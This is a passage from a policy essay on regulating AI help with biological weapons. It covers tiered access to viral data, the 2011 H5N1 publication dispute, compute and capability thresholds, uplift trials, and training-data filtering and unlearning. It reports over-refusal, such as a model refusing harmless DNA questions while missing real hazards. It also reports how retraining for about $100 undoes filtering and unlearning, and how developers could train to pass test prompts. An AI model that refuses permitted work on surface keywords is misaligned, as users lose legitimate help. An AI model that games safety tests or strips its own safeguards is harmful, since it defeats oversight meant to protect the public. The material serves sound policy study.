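| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who used what |
| 2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: which hosts they infect, how they cross between species, how they escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
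| 3 | For virus families likely to infect people: how they spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes a variant worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results would leave it. Researchers in England already analyse health records this way.

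The case for restricting data rests on results from two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did poorly on tasks involving viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people, it improved at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports restricting viral data in general, but the boundaries between the levels are more speculative. The upper levels are based on the assumption that the most dangerous data are laboratory measurements of what a virus's genes do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that they would have to revise the levels if such models become good enough.

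The proposal covers only newly created data, because data that is already public cannot practically be withdrawn. It would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because health agencies then need to share data quickly. Drafters should settle the terms of that exception in advance. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* points out that the pressure to share during an outbreak conflicts directly with controls on access.

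The same article describes a third schedule, which the non-profit NTI published in January 2026. It sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and sets how thoroughly users should be checked at each. The article's author, an academic at the University of Virginia, doubts that university laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward researchers for releasing their models openly.

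### The bird flu papers

All these schedules assume that qualified people can agree on what to restrict. The two bird flu papers of 2011 tested that assumption. The H5N1 virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

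The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, at first unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main finding, so that health agencies could prepare, but leave out the methods and details. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the members' explanation, in which they admitted that such advice was unprecedented in the life sciences. The government agreed and began work on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

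In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read both the full and the redacted papers. They concluded that redaction was not viable because no system existed for sending confidential details to laboratories in many countries, and nobody had settled who would qualify to receive them or who would decide. Some participants added that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

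The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority judged Fouchier's data "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority judged the data "immediately and directly enabling", because the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain.

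They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations would help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early, while the minority feared it would distract the agencies from mutations that natural viruses were more likely to acquire. A more detailed schedule would not have resolved either dispute, because both depended on unsettled questions about the virus.

In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason for the reversal. He said the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. If he is right, the compromise failed because there was no way to distribute the details, which left only full publication or suppression. BioTIER's middle class could fail in the same way if the law takes effect before there is a reliable system for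 verifying researchers.

### New threats and near copies

The bird flu dispute also produced a list that was out of date within months. In February 2013 the US health department issued a framework for deciding whether to fund such experiments, but it covered only H5N1. Early that year people in China were already dying of another strain, H7N9, and Epstein recounts that the department extended the framework to it in August. Later policies covered a general category, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, but general terms can be ambiguous. "Gain-of-function", the usual name for experiments that make a virus more dangerous, can also mean any change that gives an organism a new property, and Epstein says this ambiguity complicated a decade of debate.

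Drug law covers near copies of listed drugs through its rule on analogues. An information law could similarly cover any answer that provides help substantially similar to that of a listed answer, but its drafters would have to define "similar".

A request's wording is a poor test of whether the information should be restricted. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusals tend to follow surface language, so a model may refuse a harmless task that contains flagged keywords but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist recounts that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This is one user's experience, but it shows how a restriction can be both too broad and too narrow.

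Similar effect is a better test but harder to apply, because a provider would have to compare the practical value of two explanations. Drug law limits its analogue rule to substances meant for human consumption. The closest equivalent for information is what the user means to do with it, which providers often cannot tell. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. The company said that intent was difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. *Know your scientist* concludes that restrictions on content are inadequate for biology unless providers also check who is asking.

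### A public or a secret list

People can obey a rule only if they know what it covers. The European Union publishes exact percentage limits for explosives precursors, which shopkeepers need in order to apply the rules. But attackers could use an equally exact list of dangerous information as a guide. If the list were secret, scientists could not challenge its entries, and courts and journalists could not notice if it grew to cover large parts of microbiology. It might not stay secret for long either, since anyone can question a chatbot and note what it refuses.

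SecureBio publishes its three classes and a few sample prompts, but gives the full set of prompts only to developers and to biosecurity researchers it has vetted. Marshall and colleagues also found one theme on which most of the 52 models answered every question. They left its name out of their results because it would have shown attackers where safeguards are weakest.

A statute could divide its schedule in much the same way, publishing the categories and the criteria for listing while keeping detailed examples and known gaps in a confidential annex for the companies that must apply them. Governments already keep details of nuclear weapons secret under public rules. Keeping test prompts secret also keeps the test valid, because a developer that has the prompts can train a model to pass without making it safer in general. SecureBio withholds some prompts even from developers so that it can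 detect this.

### Who changes the list

For now, a private organisation, SecureBio, is writing what may become the standard. It developed its classification with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others. Several AI companies helped to cover the costs, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the classification or the prompts. Developers have begun to cite results on these prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that the new model scored 64.6 per cent on the prompts it should refuse and 97.2 per cent on those it should answer. If enough companies do this, SecureBio's classification will become the industry standard without a vote in any legislature.

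Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They would not leave the job to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of America's research oversight while being the world's largest funder of basic research. Their argument mirrors Lawrence and Pozen's case for taking drug scheduling away from the DEA, since a funder may be too lenient with the scientists it supports, just as an enforcement agency may be too strict.

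Under the proposed rules, scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data have no such deadline or independent appeals body. They can take months to decide, and researchers find their refusals difficult or impossible to appeal. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, whom many American research policies don't cover.

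The plan is weakest on definitions. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for asking whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which they consider too vague for scientists to apply consistently. But their own levels also depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They expect the board to replace the phrase with named virus families, types of data and quantities, which leaves the board most of the work of writing a schedule.

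They also want the board to review the rules regularly, but the history of marijuana suggests that an agency with a duty to review can still leave an entry in place for decades. A firmer rule would make each entry expire after a few years unless the board renewed it based on new evidence, much as the DEA's emergency orders lapse. Expiry suits information particularly well because a restricted method can later appear in textbooks, whereas heroin is as potent as it was in 1970. Once the method is widely published, restricting it hinders researchers without keeping anything from an attacker.

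## Setting a threshold and testing whether a model crosses it

Once an authority has listed the kinds of information it considers dangerous, it has to decide how much help a model may give before the rules apply. For hydrogen peroxide, the European Union set the threshold at 12 per cent, a concentration that any competent laboratory can measure. For AI models, governments and companies have tried basing thresholds on training computation, the abilities a model shows in tests, and estimates of the harm it would add. Computation is the easiest to measure, but the public cares about harm, which nobody can yet measure reliably in advance.

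### Training compute

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties. The total is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model reads. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on about 15.6 trillion fragments:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

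Most of the figures that lawmakers have chosen are close to this.

| Measure | Training operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order, general models | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| The same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
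| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed December 2025, with duties due to start in January 2027 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below all the American thresholds for general models. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for biology models because these specialised models are far smaller than chatbots.

A developer can calculate a model's total training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check it without asking the model anything dangerous. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

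*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that compute is a bad legal trigger and that company size would be a better one. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which works through a problem before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, so its ability depends partly on computing power used after training. Small models have also become strong. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A few months after the full-size o1 came out, o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding.

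Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators could agree on how to count the computing used to train a model. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and the total might or might not include that work. Runs crash and restart from an earlier point, so regulators would need a rule for the lost work. A future model might go on learning after release, and then every conversation could add to its total. If a model over the threshold designs a more efficient successor that stays under it, lawmakers would have to decide whether to treat the successor as over the threshold too. They could answer these questions, but different states would probably answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to count in ways that keep their totals just below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models.

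Small but capable models are a particular concern when restricting dangerous information. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in SecureBio's tests, uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion fragments of text, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. Willingness to answer is not the same as ability, but a compute threshold used to select models for testing would have left this one untested. High compute is a good reason to examine a model, but any law that relies on it also needs a way to cover models below the threshold, since low compute is a weak reason to exempt them. The European Commission already has the power to designate such models.

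### Measured capability

A capability threshold describes something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards or legal duties. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better guide to risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. Most weapons-related thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model than with their other resources alone.

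Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophe. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold much like CB-1. A model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021.

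The new laws leave the wording of thresholds to the companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as one involving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach. In the EU, companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the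 model has not reached. Anthropic lists SB 53 and the European code among the regimes that apply to it.

None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for capability that a regulator could enforce the way the EU enforces 12 per cent. They use compute and revenue to decide which companies to cover, then rely on those companies to define "significantly" or "meaningful". Congress similarly left "potential for abuse" undefined, but it left the definition to an agency rather than to drug manufacturers. AI companies can also revise their definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons.

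The September system card shows how much judgement goes into applying such words. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 without the safeguards. It asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

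In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell those two teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the two on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

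Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A regulator could read the same evidence differently. The crop exercise suggests that a model can already replace some specialists, at least on paper, and the three people who gave the chemistry ratings disagreed almost as widely as the scale allows. Anthropic said in June that whether the previous version, Mythos 5, stayed under CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5.

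Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treats its strongest models as if they did. This has become normal practice. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* summarises an international scientific report which found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer may also restrict a model that it judges to be below a threshold. Anthropic put extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1's biology abilities although it had placed the model below CB-2. According to Anthropic, the public version of Mythos 5 was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model in August.

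Such caution is reasonable for a company that can quickly loosen its own rules. A statute that restricted every model whose developer could not prove it harmless would be much harsher because such proof, as the trials below suggest, is very hard to get.

### Estimated risk

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, according to Koessler and colleagues, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

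For an AI model and a single kind of attack, the calculation would look roughly like this:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model adds 100 expected deaths a year if ten groups try each year, but only one if a single group tries every ten years. The expected harm from the same model therefore depends on how often groups attempt attacks, which no laboratory test can measure. Aviation regulators have records from a great many flights, but there is no comparable record of attacks carried out with AI's help. Greater uplift also need not raise the risk in proportion. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*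 associated a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, and add that a company that needs a low estimate to release a model has an incentive to produce one. They still want governments to set risk thresholds, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a legislature has more right to decide that than a company. They propose choosing an acceptable level of risk, working out roughly which abilities would push a model over it, and testing for those abilities.

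European legislators did much the same with peroxide, setting a percentage limit that shopkeepers can apply without knowing anything about terrorism. The link between risk and a measurable number is much weaker for AI, but without some such link a capability threshold is arbitrary. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its system cards.

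### An uplift trial, from recruitment to scoring

The most direct way to measure capability is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. One of the largest is Amazon's study of attack planning, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026). They tested an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released.

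The researchers wanted people with a little relevant education. For the biological part, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Manual checks left 527 usable entries across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear parts of the study.

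Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a target, a weapon and a budget, which was $7,500 in every part except the nuclear one. They had to write a plan covering each stage from obtaining materials to avoiding the police. In three of the four parts, the attack had to aim for at least 100 casualties. The nuclear plan was about smuggling material.

For each type of weapon, the participants worked in three groups of about 45. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and the third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design tests separately whether the model helps people make a plan and whether it helps them improve one. For at least one type of weapon, having the model from the start and getting it on the second day changed some scores in opposite directions.

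Specialists in the science and in terrorist operations then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. At least four experts scored each plan on measures such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and more experts joined when the scores were far apart. The researchers had defined material uplift before the trial. The model had to raise scores on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 per cent of the scale, both for people starting afresh and for people revising.

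Only the radiological plans met this test. The chemical ones came close on operational matters, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then added training and filters to address this, and the model fell below the limit in a repeat of the trial.

In the same study, the model exceeded the threshold for material uplift for only one type of weapon, but it exceeded the threshold on another criterion for all four. Experts rated whether the model's instruction reached the level of a teacher with a doctorate, and the researchers set the cut-off at 10 per cent of cases. The model reached that level in 69 per cent of cases for chemical weapons, 68 per cent for radiological, 26 per cent for nuclear and 19 per cent for biological.

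Gupta and colleagues deserve credit for setting the rules in advance, which few earlier studies had done. But a strict rule applied to groups of 45 will miss modest effects, so the biological result does not rule out that the model helped. The experts were also guessing whether the plans would work, since nobody carried them out, and a plan that reads well can still fail at the first step.

Earlier trials of written plans were much smaller. The think tank RAND compared 15 teams, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards it had removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the consultancy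 Deloitte graded the results against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic tried a similar exercise with biologists who had doctorates. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

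### Novices in the laboratory

Written plans leave out practical skill, which the staff at Stepnogorsk lacked. To test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week study in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all with their safety filters off.

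The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

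The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models to finish. So few people finished in either group that the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their best estimate from a statistical model of all five tasks was that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A law that restricts a model only when someone has proved uplift would leave these models unrestricted, while a law that restricts a model unless someone has ruled out a doubling would restrict them.

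Whether a study finds significant uplift can depend on which participants are counted. In the cell-growing task, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 5.9 per cent, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent for significance. Some participants had dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among those who attended nearly all of them, the figures were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64, and the probability was 2.5 per cent, which is below the cut-off. Medical trials usually count everyone, because the people who stay may differ from those who leave. But those who stayed may be the more relevant group here, because an attacker is by definition someone who persists.

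There were other signs that the models helped. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong pieces for assembling DNA.

Those errors affect how long the result stays valid. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right DNA fragments, of whom only 12 completed the task, which suggested that poor lab technique was the obstacle. But many had ordered both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent rather than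 21.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the earlier trial, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. This will remain uncertain until someone runs one, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been the most skilful. But the earlier trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after newer models had replaced several of those tested. A regulator who waited for laboratory evidence on each model would usually reach a decision when few people still used it.

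### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test takes hours instead of months. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, some with photographs, about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary by a co-author of the laboratory trial (METR, 2026). That summer, o3 was among the models that failed to help novices complete the trial's central tasks.

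High scores on such tests no longer reveal much by themselves. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent progress is concentrated in the hardest tasks. A threshold based on a test score can therefore go out of date as quickly as one based on compute.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave such tests to people as well as models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Another 47, who could program, took on longer computing tasks. The people with models did better on seven of the eight tests and beat experts on three of the four tests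 with expert scores.

The exception was a virology design task in which every participant received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference too small to show which group did better. A mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less reliable, but it fits the idea of practical obscurity, that a model helps partly by finding the right document and so helps less when the user already has it.

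On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a more skilled user could achieve. The contrast with the laboratory results also suggests that uplift may be much greater for computer work than for laboratory work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes.

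### One result, several verdicts

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether the regulator measures the absolute or the relative change in scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models. The score with models was 22.6 percentage points higher in absolute terms and 5.4 times as high in relative terms.

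The same change can be expressed in a third way, as a ratio of odds, which is easily confused with a ratio of accuracies. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones. At 5.1 per cent the odds are about 1 to 19, and at 27.7 per cent they are about 1 to 2.6, or 7.1 times as high. Zhang and colleagues write that, for all the tests together, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but this headline figure is also a ratio of odds, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about 3.4 times. A statute that set its limit at "four times" without specifying the measure would be open to legal challenge.

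The choice of comparison matters even more. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2 per cent on the same test. The table applies five possible rules to the one result. Amazon used the 10-point margin.

| Rule for being over the limit | Result | Over? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 points better than novices with the internet | 22.6 points better | Yes |
| At least five times as good as novices with the internet | 5.4 times | Yes |
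| At least as good as experts with the internet | 27.7 against 22.2 per cent | Yes |
| At least 10 points better than experts with the internet | 5.5 points better | No |
| Right more often than wrong | 27.7 per cent | No |

Each of these rules has some merit. The comparison with other novices shows how much the model helps the people regulators worry about most. The comparison with experts shows whether the model gives help that used to require a trained person, though it was not quite fair here because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The last rule makes sense because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who gets nearly three-quarters of them wrong is unlikely to finish.

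The relative measure is the easiest to abuse. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent is fivefold, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is only twofold but far more alarming. A rule that uses a ratio should therefore also require a minimum absolute change or a minimum success rate with the model.

Regulators also have to decide whether the comparison group, which does not have the new model, may use older ones. If it may, a company can release a series of models, each four points better than the last, without any of them crossing a 10-point limit, even though the sixth is 20 points better than the first. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 prevents this. SB 53 partly prevents it too, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general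 kind.

A fixed starting point also becomes less useful as models improve. Before long, nearly all models, including some that anyone can download, will give an attacker far more help than the internet of 2021 did. The threshold will then no longer separate exceptional models from ordinary ones, and restricting a new model will achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from an old one. The law could reasonably use the fixed comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and a comparison with what is available now to decide whether withholding it would make anyone safer.

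## Enforcing the restriction in training data, weights and answers

When a model crosses the threshold, its developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove the knowledge after training, keep the weights closed, train the model to refuse, screen questions and answers with a separate program, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. The first two measures change what the model knows, so they can still have some effect after the weights are public. The others depend wholly or largely on the developer keeping control of the model.

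### Leaving material out of training

Training sets hold hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to choose which ones to drop. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a filtering method that took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), began with a list of terms associated with biological threats. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training set. A classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, then processed the rest to pick out those that were really about dangerous biology.

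The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter used the word list without the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, 8.42 per cent of the main training set. On one of two tests of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as models protected by other methods.

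This filter offers limited protection because retraining can reverse it cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost at under $100 for someone who has suitable text and knows how to use it. Other people could then download the retrained copy without needing that skill.

Maiwald and colleagues trained different sizes of ESM-2, a family of specialised models that learn patterns in protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered versions improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model took at most about $80 of computing. Most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that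 includes HIV, while predictions about the influenza family hardly suffered. A developer could therefore remove all viral proteins from its training data and still produce a model with an ability that worries regulators.

Both cost estimates assume that the attacker has the missing data. The protection from filtering would last much longer if the data were also hard to get, which is a good reason to combine filtering with Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed controls on new data about viruses. Filtering offers much less protection against a skilled attacker when the facts are already in published papers.

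Deciding how much training data to remove is partly a matter of judgment. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, applied three keyword lists to a large collection of coronavirus research articles. A short, precise list removed 0.46 per cent of the collection, a human-chosen list of biosafety terms removed 20.87 per cent, and a comprehensive list removed 70.40 per cent. The lists would remove far less of ordinary web text, but a vaccine researcher would want a model to have read these articles. Meng and Zhang measured only how much each list removed, so their figures don't show which list, if any, would keep a model from learning something dangerous. A statute that required developers to "filter hazardous biology" would permit any of the three lists.

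Finer filters discard less useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

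Another approach lets the model learn the subject but confines the knowledge to a group of weights that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that, in a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It was also less affected by wrongly labelled documents. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, a developer could keep two versions, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else, which would suit a licensing scheme well.

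In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge. With a model of a billion weights, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. All these experiments used small models and mostly harmless stand-in subjects, so the numbers may not hold for the largest chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some abilities but warns that, with very large training sets, it can be expensive and error-prone and can lower the quality of the data.

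Even if filtering removes all the dangerous information from the training data, a model can still use that information when it is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer, so a model with web access can look up some of what it never learned. They add that people could do the same search themselves. A company that keeps its model's weights private could use this ability to control access, by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for verified researchers.

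### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Developers can instead adjust the model's weights so that it does badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. Researchers call this unlearning, and it avoids the expense of retraining from scratch.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Both did about equally well on ordinary tests. But after further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filter kept working. A company that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own paperwork could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Glarou and Jaggi also report that retraining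 rapidly undoes unlearning.

A regulator who only asks the model questions cannot tell whether dangerous information is absent from the model or only suppressed in its answers. If the model's weights will be public, the test should include some retraining.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking can stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the question. The two methods therefore work better together, and both are more effective when a closed provider uses them, because its users can't freely alter the weights.

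### Keeping the weights closed

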